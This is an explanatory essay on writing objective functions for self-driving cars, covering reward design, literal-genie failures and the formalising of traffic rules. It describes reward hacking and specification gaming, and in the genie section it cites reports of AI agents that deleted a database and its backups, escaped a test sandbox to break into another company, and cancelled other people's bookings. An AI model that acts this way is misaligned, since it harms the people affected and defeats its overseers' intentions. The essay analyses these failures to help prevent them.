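# Writing the objective function of a self-driving car: traffic law, prompt arrival and risk to human life

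## What a driving objective is and where it enters the car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates. For a long time engineers built these cars from separate programs, such as one to detect objects and another to plan a path, and wrote many of the driving rules by hand. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift from these rule-based pipelines to large neural networks that turn raw sensor readings directly into driving actions. Such a network learns to drive when a training program adjusts its internal numbers to raise a score. The formula for the score is called the objective function, or objective, and people have to write it. They have to decide what counts as good driving, which includes obeying traffic law, arriving promptly and not endangering anyone. Because a car that only avoided danger would never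 leave its parking space, they also have to decide how much weight to give each part.

Public discussion of ethics in self-driving cars has focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable accident. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that this focus is mistaken, because a trolley case involves one decision with known consequences, whereas a car makes many decisions in sequence on uncertain information. Training also cannot settle a dilemma unless someone has already specified the right answer. In her view, the engineers who choose the objectives and the trade-offs between them are the ones making the moral choices.

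### Scoring a trip

A hypothetical driverless van carries parcels 10 km across a town, from a depot to a shop. All its figures are illustrative.

The van's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it perceives to what it does. It does not perceive everything. A pedestrian may be standing behind a parked lorry, and the policy has to act on probabilities. One complete run, with all its positions, speeds and events, is a trajectory, which textbooks write as τ. At each step of the trajectory the van receives a reward, a number that may be negative, and the sum of the rewards is the return:

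G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Suppose the objective subtracts 1 point for every minute on the road and 6 points for every breach of traffic law, and adds 50 points on delivery. Suppose also that the run consists of five 2 km legs, and each leg is one step.

| Leg | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes on a clear road | −4 |
| 2 | 5 minutes, with a wait at a red light | −5 |
| 3 | 3 minutes, over the 30 km/h limit past a school | −3 − 6 = −9 |
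| 4 | 4 minutes on a clear road | −4 |
| 5 | 4 minutes, then delivery | −4 + 50 = +46 |
| Return | 20 minutes | 24 |

At the legal speed the third leg takes 4 minutes and loses 4 points, so the lawful trip scores 29, which is 5 more than the speeding one. If the penalty for a breach is lowered from 6 points to half a point, the speeding trip scores 29.5 and beats the lawful one. The two trips tie when the penalty is exactly 1 point, because the minute saved by speeding is worth 1 point. Whoever set the penalty at half a point may not have intended to allow speeding past schools, but it makes speeding the higher-scoring choice.

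Training cares about the policy and not about one lucky trip, so the quantity it tries to raise is the expected return, the average over all the trips the policy might produce:

J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy

A brisk policy for the van might return 29 on an ordinary trip and crash once in 1,000 trips, while a gentle one might return 26 and crash once in 10,000. Both crash rates are unrealistically high, to keep the sums readable. If a trip that ends in a crash scores −1,000 in total, J is 0.999 × 29 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 27.97, for the brisk policy and about 25.90 for the gentle one. Training would favour the brisk policy, which has ten times the crashes, unless a trip that ended in a crash scored below about −3,300.

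J can't be observed directly, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), whose notation this is, point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the mean return over sampled trips is an unbiased estimate of it. That estimate can still be unreliable when the sample is small. About nine times in ten, a batch of 100 test trips under the brisk policy would contain no crash, and its average return of 29 would make the policy look better than it is.

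Other fields use different terms for these ideas. Specialists in planning and control minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and economists maximise a utility. Many learning methods also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per leg, the 50 points for delivery would count as only 33 at the depot. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and omit it when they calculate what a trip is worth.

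### From training to the street

An objective can act on the van at several points. The earliest is usually imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine driving networks, gives the standard form. For each recorded situation, developers compute a loss, which measures the gap between what the human driver did and what the network proposes. They then adjust the network to reduce the average loss. The formula has no terms for law, time or harm, which influence the network only through the habits of the recorded drivers. The loss conveys those habits crudely. The survey notes that two proposed paths can be equally close to the human one even though one is smooth and the other lurches between brake and accelerator. Small errors also add up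 once the network is driving, because each one leads to a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings.

That is one reason why developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and training raises its expected return. They have to write out the reward for this stage in full. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which is unusually explicit about its reward, scores stretches of 32 steps, each a tenth of a second long. If a stretch has no collision or serious departure from the road, each step earns the progress made along the route, multiplied by six quality factors: staying on the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, comfort and time to collision (the seconds left before an impact if nobody changes speed or course). Penalties for near-critical situations are then subtracted. Before penalties, a step with progress of 0.8 and perfect quality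 earns 0.8, or 0.4 if the factor for time to collision drops to 0.5. Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, a smooth ride cannot make up for a near miss. A stationary car earns nothing, and progress beyond what the speed limit allows earns nothing extra. None of the six factors refers to traffic lights.

The reward is seldom the only thing that shapes the final policy. Yang and colleagues include an extra term in the general objective that can keep the new policy close to the one learned by imitation, so the van's final driving would depend on both the reward and the recorded drivers.

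A planner can also use an objective on the road, without any training. It generates several candidate trajectories, scores each and takes the best. Behind a double-parked lorry, the van's candidates might be to wait, to edge past at 15 km/h or to swing out at 40 km/h, and the weights decide which it takes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) publishes its planner's weights: −1.5 for collision, 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. The ratios mean little without the scale on which the planner measures each quantity. On a benchmark of hard scenes, changing the weights made only a small difference, but deleting a term hurt performance, and deleting progress hurt it most. On another benchmark with more interaction between vehicles, deleting the collision terms did more damage. Good results on test scenes with few close encounters are evidently poor evidence that a collision weight is right.

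Finally, the metric a benchmark uses to rank competing systems on a common set of scenes is also an objective. NAVSIM, a public benchmark built on recorded traffic, combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress into one score. Researchers now often train on that score directly. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses it as the reward and, in a later stage, adds a bonus for progress only to trajectories with full marks on the other four checks. It then evaluates the trained system on the original score. This compares methods fairly but doesn't test the score itself, because if the score omits something important, training ignores it and the evaluation can't reveal the omission.

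### What companies disclose

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports using most of these methods. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in simulation, where the driving network receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions", and a separate AI system, the Critic, that grades driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress through turns and comfortable braking. Another layer on board the car checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop when a plan fails. Traffic law is therefore both a criterion for the Critic's grades and a limit on what the car may do. Neither post gives a formula or a weight, or explains how delay counts. Jones (2025),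 in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that the 2025 post followed a few deadly incidents involving pets.

In *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, Tesla describes its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and says that respect for traffic rules emerges from the learning. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that training on human data teaches the cars values aligned with human ones, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla also uses reinforcement learning. The April 2026 release notes, which appear in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage and added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small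 animals. The notes don't include the size of those rewards or what they trade against. Tesla does disclose one trade-off in the dossier, where it asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep pace with surrounding traffic.

So an outsider can list some of the things these companies score but cannot work out how any of them are weighted against each other. For example, the published material does not allow even a rough guess at how many minutes either system would delay a trip to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone.

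### What the score may have to count

An attribute is a measured outcome included in an objective. The table shows the main candidate attributes for the van, adapted from Knox and colleagues' lists of attributes and stakeholders.

| Attribute | What one could measure | Who has a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | whether the parcel reaches the shop | shop, delivery firm |
| Time | minutes from depot to door | shop, delivery firm |
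| Harm | deaths, injuries, damage to property | pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars |
| Legality | breaches of traffic law, by kind | regulators, other road users |
| Comfort | acceleration, and how abruptly it changes | passengers, if any |
| Energy and wear | electricity, tyres, brakes, road surface | van's owner, the authority that maintains the road |
| Effects on others | queues, noise, pollution | other drivers, residents, society at large |

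A quick delivery mostly benefits people other than those it puts at risk, and any choice of weights balances one group's interests against the other's. Knox and colleagues add that the right weights may differ by region, by manufacturer and even for the same car in different contexts, so an ideal design might need many objectives instead of one. They found no established method for measuring how well an objective fits the interests of the people it affects.

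In practice researchers work with a shorter list. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms they found into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Energy, wear and effects on the town have no separate category. Some of the effects on the town hardly show up in a single trip. If the van cuts through a residential street to save two minutes, the residents barely notice, but they would notice five hundred vans doing the same. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, argues that designers should model such fleet-wide effects, including congestion, pollution and people's access to shops and jobs, and that a crude measure of them is better than none.

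### Outcomes, behaviours and double counting

An objective can score an outcome, such as an injury, or a behaviour that somebody believes will prevent it, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues agree with the standard textbooks that it should score outcomes and leave the policy to learn how to bring about the desired ones. A penalty on changing lanes can discourage the safest move, for example when a pedestrian near the kerb starts acting unpredictably and the car should move into the next lane. More fundamentally, they argue that if fuel and injuries both matter and are weighted correctly, doing slightly worse on one for a larger gain on the other is an improvement. Lane-keeping has no value of its own, so a policy that scores higher on it at the expense of safety is worse.

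The advice is hard to follow because serious outcomes are rare, and a network learns slowly from rare events. Published rewards therefore include many terms for behaviour. Adding reward for behaviour thought helpful is known as reward shaping. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists rewards for keeping a safe time gap and a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a penalty for collisions with a continuous term for risky driving, such as a short time to collision. I think Gilbert's defence of crude measures conflicts with Knox's advice less than it seems to, because a rough estimate of whether people can reach a decent food shop is still an estimate of an outcome.

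Leaving an attribute out is also a decision, because it gives that attribute zero weight. If the objective has no term for wear, it favours mounting a kerb whenever that saves the van a second. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications whose rewards omit comfort. An objective can also include an attribute but represent it poorly. Many rewards deduct the same fixed sum for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative in the review multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed. With v in metres per second, the penalty for an impact at 50 km/h is then about 45 times that for one at 7 km/h.

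The opposite mistake is to count one harm twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective that penalises both collisions and repair costs. For example, suppose the van's penalty is 1,000 points for any collision, plus points for the repair bill. Hitting a wall and denting the van might add 200 points for repairs, making 1,200 in total, while knocking down a cyclist without damaging the van would add only 1,000, so the objective would rank hitting the wall as the worse accident. The remedy is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the van, and to count the van's repairs once.

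Legality is harder to separate out, because an offence such as running a red light is also dangerous. If the objective already penalizes the risk of injury, a further penalty for the offence may count the same danger twice. A separate penalty is justified only if obeying the law matters for some other reason, for instance because other road users rely on it, and the size of the penalty should depend on how much that reason matters.

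## The comparison with a genie that grants wishes literally

An objective for the van starts as a wish in ordinary words, such as "get the parcels there quickly and safely". Someone turns the words into a formula, and training then raises the van's score under that formula, whether or not it still matches the wish. People who write about AI often compare this with the tale of a genie who grants a wish exactly as worded, to the regret of the person who made it. One way to test the comparison is to reword the wish several times and work out the literal optimum of each wording, which is the behaviour that scores highest under it. The figures for the van are again illustrative.

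### The van's wish in successive wordings

Under "arrive as fast as possible", the van loses one point per minute until it reaches the shop. A lawful trip of 21 minutes scores −21, while driving the 10 km at 100 km/h takes 6 minutes and scores −6. The van therefore scores best by driving as fast as its motor and tyres allow, through red lights and across pavements where that is shorter. The formula penalises crashes that wreck the van, because it then never arrives, but the van loses no points for knocking down a cyclist without slowing. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers, describes a passenger who tells an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

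Under the objective "never crash", the car loses 1,000 points for each crash and nothing else affects its score. The best possible score is 0. Every trip carries some chance of a crash, so the car can only be sure of scoring 0 if it stays parked at the depot.

A van can also end up parked under a more sensible objective. Knox and colleagues describe a learner that still drives badly and faces a heavy penalty for collisions. It may correctly find that driving scores worse than staying put, and so stop moving before it has learned to drive well. In that case the objective may be fine, but the learner has stopped improving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

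"Arrive without crashing" adds 50 points for delivery, which is enough for a van that drives competently to score higher by leaving the depot than by staying parked. But the formula has no term for time. As long as driving more slowly makes a crash less likely, the van scores best by crawling. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, the trip takes two hours and a long queue forms behind the van.

"Make progress along the route" looks like a cure for both the parked van and the crawling one, and many published rewards include something like it. Knox and colleagues examine the obvious formula, which scores each step by the share of the route it covers:

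progress in a step = (distance left before the step − distance left after it) ÷ length of the whole route

The steps of a completed trip add up to 1. Suppose two policies are each given 100 trips. The first always drives 5 km and stops, so it earns 0.5 every time. The second completes 50 trips and never starts the other 50, so it earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5. The formula ranks them equally, although the first policy never delivers a load. Knox and colleagues remark that they would rather commute with a service that cancels half its rides than one that always drops them halfway.

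Taken literally, this wording gives its highest score to a policy that reaches the shop, since only a completed trip earns the full 1. But it misranks policies that fall short of that optimum, which matters a good deal in practice because training consists of comparing imperfect policies.

### Measuring promptness

The halfway problem arises because the formula gives every kilometre the same value. Parcels left 5 km from the shop are no use to it, and someone has to fetch the van. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst place to drop a passenger is generally far from both the start and the destination. Scoring arrival as yes or no would fix this, but it would also treat a van that stops round the corner from the shop as no better than one that stops halfway.

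The value of arriving also depends on what happens afterwards. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger going to a drug store, who may need medicine urgently or may just want a snack. The car usually can't tell which. They suggest that passengers could choose to say when a trip is important, and a delivery firm could mark urgent loads.

None of this yet measures how promptly the van arrives. The table scores six trips in four ways, with a deadline of 25 minutes.

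| Trip | Progress | Minus 1 point per minute | The same, plus 50 points on delivery | 1 point if delivered by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in 20 minutes | 1 | −20 | 30 | 1 |
| Delivered in 24 minutes | 1 | −24 | 26 | 1 |
| Delivered in 26 minutes | 1 | −26 | 24 | 0 |
| Delivered in 60 minutes | 1 | −60 | −10 | 0 |
| Abandoned halfway after 10 minutes | 0.5 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Never leaves the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

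Progress over a whole trip doesn't measure promptness, since a 20-minute trip and a 60-minute trip both score 1. Progress does reward speed when it is scored over a fixed time, such as the 3.2 seconds described in the previous section, because a faster car covers more ground.

If the van is scored on trip time alone, it scores highest by never leaving. Adding 50 points for delivery puts the ordinary trips in a sensible order, but the hour-long delivery still scores below staying at the depot. The bonus makes 50 minutes the longest trip worth making, a limit that whoever chose the bonus may not have noticed.

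A deadline is often closer to what people mean by promptness. A shop that opens at nine needs its stock by nine and gains little from having it at half past eight. The choice of measure can change which road is best. Suppose one road always takes 24 minutes, while another takes 18 minutes on nine days out of ten and 40 minutes on the tenth. The unreliable road is faster on average, at 20.2 minutes, so it scores better under an objective that counts minutes. The reliable road scores better under an objective with a 25-minute deadline, because it meets the deadline every day.

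The weakness of a deadline is the sudden drop in score when it passes. Suppose the van earns 50 points for delivering on time and nothing for delivering late, and loses 6 points for speeding, the penalty used in the previous section. It has 500 m to go and 30 seconds left. At 60 km/h it arrives just in time and scores 44. At the legal 30 km/h it arrives half a minute late and scores 0. Once the deadline has passed, delivering the parcels no longer earns any points, so the objective gives the van no incentive to deliver them. If the objective instead deducted 1 point per minute, speeding would save half a point but lose 6.

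A compromise is to deduct nothing for the first 25 minutes and one point for each minute after that. This removes the sudden drop, but someone still has to decide how many points to deduct per late minute. That depends on how much risk to life is acceptable to save a minute, which a later section discusses.

### Where the comparison comes from

Stories about wishes that go wrong are very old, but the version about machines begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He wrote in 1960 that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, quotes the warning in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that economics, statistics and control theory share the problem, because each studies how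 to achieve an objective and takes the objective as given. He proposes a machine that starts out unsure of what people want and learns it by watching their choices.

Wiener's proviso about interference matters here because the van's engineers can change its objective between rounds of training. That puts them in a better position than someone with a genie, although they can't undo an accident.

In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that when people leave the choice of means to a servant, a wider range of possible methods exposes them to more accidents. He also doubted that people know what they want, and suggested that people offered three wishes would do well to start by asking the genie what they want most. The delivery firm faces this problem when it chooses between the road that is faster on average and the one that is always on time, because it may never have considered which it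 prefers. According to Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015), a report on a lecture by Russell, the third wish is always a plea to undo the first two.

The most detailed version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His genie is a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine and keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user points the device at her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Ruling out one bad outcome leaves others possible. If the user excludes explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

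Yudkowsky explains that the user never considers blowing up the building, because people discard such plans before they become aware of them. The wish therefore seems much safer than it is. He concludes that no wish is safe unless the genie shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement, in which case the wisher hardly needs to say anything. His scoring rule, distance from the building, is similar to the van's progress along its route, since both normally increase when things go well.

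Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recorded a conversation that linked the genie comparison to ordinary engineering. Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room, so it loses none for knocking over a vase in its way. He said that people do not work like this, since a parent driving children to school also takes care not to run anyone over. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, replied that this sounded like the classic genie story. Amodei agreed that the systems of the time were often this literal, but he hoped that later ones would have more common sense.

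### When missing variables go to extremes

The robot is indifferent to the vase, which is in its way. Russell (2014) makes a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine*, arguing that when a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell calls this the old story of the genie in the lamp.

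The van shows how it happens. At a steady speed of v km/h, the 10 km take 600/v minutes, so an objective that counts only time is

S(v) = −600/v

This rises with every increase in v, and the best speed is whatever the van can physically reach, say 150 km/h. Now add a cost that grows with the square of the speed, to stand for everything that gets worse as the van goes faster, including danger, noise and energy use:

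S(v) = −600/v − v²/90

The score is now −34.4 at 20 km/h, −30 at 30 km/h and −32.8 at 40 km/h, and the best speed is exactly 30 km/h. If the designers make the new penalty eight times too small, the best speed doubles to 60 km/h, which is a serious error but still far below 150 km/h. In this example, a rough estimate of the missing penalty works much better than leaving it out.

Russell wrote "often", and the claim depends on several conditions. One is that changing the missing variable must improve the score. Driving faster does, because it shortens the trip. The colour of the van doesn't affect the score, so an optimiser will probably leave it unchanged. Similarly, the vase is safe unless it stands in the robot's path. An extreme value can also be harmless or even welcome. For example, the objective "never crash" leaves out noise, and a van that stays parked to meet that objective is silent.

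The variable must also be unconstrained, as Russell specified. A governor can limit the van to 50 km/h even if the objective leaves out speed. A separate layer of software that rejects unlawful plans, such as the one Waymo describes, also constrains speed.

The score also has to keep rising as the variable moves. If an objective gives no credit for progress beyond what the speed limit allows, the car has no reason to speed, even if the formula has no term for danger. A deadline doesn't remove the reason to speed, even though arriving early earns nothing extra. Nate Soares explains why in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

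His example is Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which must fill a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom maximises its expected score, so even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can do slightly better by fetching more water in case of a leak. A formula that matched Mickey's real preferences would also include −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. The van with a deadline has the same problem. If ordinary driving gives it a 99% chance of being on time and racing gives it 99.9%, an objective that counts only the deadline favours racing every day.

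The optimiser also has to be able to find the extreme behaviour. Soares says a realistic system can't evaluate every possible action and only raises its score as far as its resources allow. A weak optimiser may therefore never reach the worst behaviour its objective permits. This limit is probably the biggest difference between a trained car and a genie.

### How well the comparison fits a trained car

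In some versions of the tale, the genie is malicious and looks for a harmful reading of the wish. *AI Isn't a Genie, It's an Intern*, a Networking Nerd blog post that objects to the comparison, describes the tale as a story about intent. The malicious genie is a poor model of the van, because a training program has no intentions. The Outcome Pump is a better model because it has no mind either. Knox and colleagues dislike even the common term "reward hacking", since it implies that the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a formula that someone else got wrong.

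The pump can also use any means that physics allows, whereas the van can only steer, brake and accelerate, so the van can't blow up a gas main or take over the traffic lights. During reinforcement learning, the van mostly tries variations on what its policy already does, and it may never come across a short cut through the park. In their review of 19 publications on learned driving, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. They suspect that the designers had caught such behaviour during testing and adjusted the reward to stop it, so the finding doesn't show that the original formulas were sound.

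An objection to the Outcome Pump by a reader of Yudkowsky's essay helps explain why the range of search matters. The reader argued that far more people are rescued from burning buildings than blown out of them, so a device that picked a likely future in which the mother is outside would probably choose a rescue. Only wishes for very unlikely things would then be dangerous. The reader had in mind a quantiliser, a hypothetical system that picks at random from the better part of the options that would ordinarily occur, rather than taking the highest-scoring option.

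In the van example, suppose that 1 driver in 10,000 in a set of recorded human trips passes the school at 100 km/h. A quantiliser that picks at random from the fastest tenth of the trips would copy that driver at most once in 1,000 runs. If it picked only from the fastest ten-thousandth, it would copy that driver every time. The two cases use the same objective and recordings and differ only in how strongly the quantiliser selects for fast trips.

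Other readers replied that the pump samples from physics rather than human habits, so it may well arrange a small disturbance that ends in an explosion more easily than a visit from the fire brigade. One participant doubted that explosions would be the easiest outcome and thought a corrupted sensor or a change of mind among the firefighters was more likely. The participant added that such bizarre results weaken the parable somewhat, because the fault lies with a strange sampling machine rather than the wish.

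A van that begins with imitation learning starts from human habits. The recorded drivers slow down when a child is chasing a ball and make room for an ambulance, and the network picks up some of this without anyone writing it into a formula. These habits are the nearest thing the van has to the shared background that people rely on when they ask each other for favours. They also include bad ones, such as speeding, and they last only as long as later training preserves them. The harder reinforcement learning optimizes a formula that counts only minutes, the closer the van gets to following that formula literally, cutting travel time at the expense of law and safety.

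### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky wrote his essay before computers could hold a sensible conversation. Current language models can read the highway code and explain why a van shouldn't cut across a pavement to save two minutes. Does that make the genie story out of date?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group to which Yudkowsky and Soares belong. In his reading, MIRI had presented two problems as hard: writing down a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to pursue that function. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what users intended rather than what they literally typed. Barnett concluded that the first problem was turning out to be easier than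 MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

The standard reply is that knowing what people want is different from being built to pursue it. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. Similarly, the van's network might be able to predict exactly what a driving examiner would object to, but if the objective counts only minutes, training does not reward the van for driving as the examiner would like.

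In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay saying that it was about how complex human values are, and therefore how much someone has to get into an AI's preferences. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that AI would be unable to understand those values. Barnett answered that he had never attributed that claim to MIRI. He meant that a usable scoring function makes the target simple again, because designers would only have to get an AI to care about the output of one program rather than the whole of human morality.

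Another participant responded with a fable about a biologist who wants a cow cell that will grow into meat in a vat. A new paper gives her a formula that scores any genome for this purpose, so she can specify the genome she wants in a line of code, but she still doesn't know how to give her cells that genome. A critic replied that the fable described the situation when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, and that researchers now have several plausible plans for using what a system knows to direct what it does.

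Barnett's point seems stronger for driving than for the superhuman systems that MIRI had in mind. Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards a score, though imperfectly. If a language model that knows the highway code grades the van's simulated trips, its knowledge becomes part of the objective. But the van then learns to earn good grades, and training can exploit any mistake in the grading. Barnett's evidence was also about text conversations, not about judging a gap in traffic.

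A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, and that this does not fit the older picture of an AI that follows a flawed goal to its logical extreme. One reviewer agreed that people in the field had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and found it implausible that Yudkowsky's essay was not about AI. Another called the post extremely important but badly executed, and said the discussion had failed to make progress.

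Events since then have complicated Barnett's picture. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), list three cases from that year in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, did what they were told in ways nobody wanted. One agent deleted a company's database and its backups. Another escaped the closed environment for a hacking test and broke into a different company's systems. A third got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. Screening for bad instructions wouldn't have helped, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), because the instructions were fine. These anecdotes don't show how often agents behave this way, but they do show that fluency in language doesn't always prevent it.

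*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, by the same two writers on Schneier on Security, proposes a score for the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, judged by what a reasonable person would have understood. It distinguishes misreading a request from fulfilling it with harmful side effects. An agent that buys a coffee plantation when asked for coffee has misread the request, while a van that forces cyclists off the road to deliver on time has fulfilled the request but endangered people. A better grasp of language would help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

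Their proposal has the same problem as the parked van. An AI could get a perfect genie score by stalling, refusing or asking endless questions, so they say the measure must not be used alone. *The Genie Problem* (2026), from the personal newsletter EHO Musings, objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT arrived and that the proposal is an incomplete way to think about the problem.

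Yudkowsky has come to distrust stories in which an AI does what people asked for and not what they wanted. He says he wrote his own when it seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. He now thinks the literal genie distracts from a worse problem, which is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any particular preference that will last as it becomes smarter. One reader disagreed, arguing that the stories still teach people to get the wish right. The van is nowhere near a superintelligence, but a milder version of Yudkowsky's doubt applies to it. Even if the objective is right, the network may learn something slightly different, such as slowing down for school signs but not for children.

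## Turning traffic rules into conditions a computer can score

The van's objective deducts 6 points for every breach of traffic law, so a program must recognise each breach. The program works with positions, speeds and distances, but legislators write in phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, thought this made it nearly impossible to check a car's behaviour formally against the rules as they stand.

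Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic law is vague partly so that courts can decide cases when evidence is lacking. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so it can apply a more exact rule. Their group, Matthias Althoff's at the Technical University of Munich, translates German traffic law into formulas in four steps. The researchers collect the legal sources, restate the rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it, define its terms as measurable quantities, and combine those terms into a formula. They then run the formula on recorded traffic.

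### A stop sign, from statute to formula

The German text for a stop sign reads, in translation, "A person operating a vehicle must stop and give way." In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cover giving way in a separate rule about priority. They restate the duty to stop as a duty to stand still in front of the stop line for at least a set time before entering the junction.

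The next step is to define the predicates, which are statements about the vehicle that are either true or false at each moment. The vehicle is standing if its speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero, which allows for measurement error. The line is ahead if the vehicle has not crossed it and is less than 1 m away. The vehicle passes the line when the line is ahead at one moment and no longer ahead at the next.

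The rule also has to express order in time, because the stop must come before the crossing. Temporal logic does this with operators, and two of them do most of the work:

G[a,b] φ ("always") is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b

F[a,b] φ ("eventually") is true at time t if φ is true at one or more moments from t + a to t + b

Without an interval, the operator covers the rest of the trip. For the van, G(speed ≤ 50) means that it never exceeds 50 km/h, and F[0, 25 min](at the shop) is the delivery deadline from the previous section. A third operator, O ("once"), looks backwards and is true if something was true at some earlier moment. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then", the stop-sign rule becomes:

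G( passes line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬working traffic light ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( line ahead ∧ standing ) ) )

Whenever the van passes the line at a stop sign and no traffic light is working, it must first have stood before the line for three seconds. Linear temporal logic, a simpler language that many earlier projects used, can express the order of events but not the three seconds. The Munich group therefore uses metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals. Signal temporal logic, which is closely related, also has time intervals and is designed for measured quantities such as speed.

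Maierhofer and colleagues tested the stop-sign rule on drone recordings of two German junctions, and about 90% of the vehicles complied. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and those counted as compliant automatically. If only 20 vehicles in 100 had faced the sign, a 90% score would mean that half of those 20 broke the rule. Most violators rolled through slowly, and some stopped on or just past the line.

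### How large is the breach?

A true-or-false formula treats 51 km/h and 90 km/h as the same offence. Robustness, a number that says by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a rule, separates them. For a limit of 50 km/h, the robustness at one moment is the margin:

margin = 50 − speed

The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin over the period, and the robustness of an "eventually" rule is the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. If the van's speed readings are 48, 52 and 49 km/h and the limit is 50 km/h, the margins are 2, −2 and 1. The robustness of "always at most 50" is therefore −2, and the robustness of "eventually at most 50" is 2.

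For the stop sign, the same calculation oddly expresses a missing second of waiting as a speed. Suppose the van stands for two seconds instead of the required three, and brakes and pulls away at 2 m/s². The best three-second stretch then includes half a second of movement at each end, with a top speed of 1 m/s. The robustness is 0.1 − 1.0, or −0.9 m/s.

Ten minutes at 52 km/h also has a robustness of −2, because robustness depends only on the worst margin. An alternative is to multiply each excess over the limit by its duration and add up the results. The table compares these two measures with a third that squares each excess first. The figures are illustrative and assume one reading per second.

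| Driving, with a limit of 50 km/h | Worst margin | Summed excess | Summed squared excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seconds at 48, 52 and 49 km/h | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten minutes at 52 km/h | −2 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| One minute at 70 km/h | −20 | 1,200 | 24,000 |

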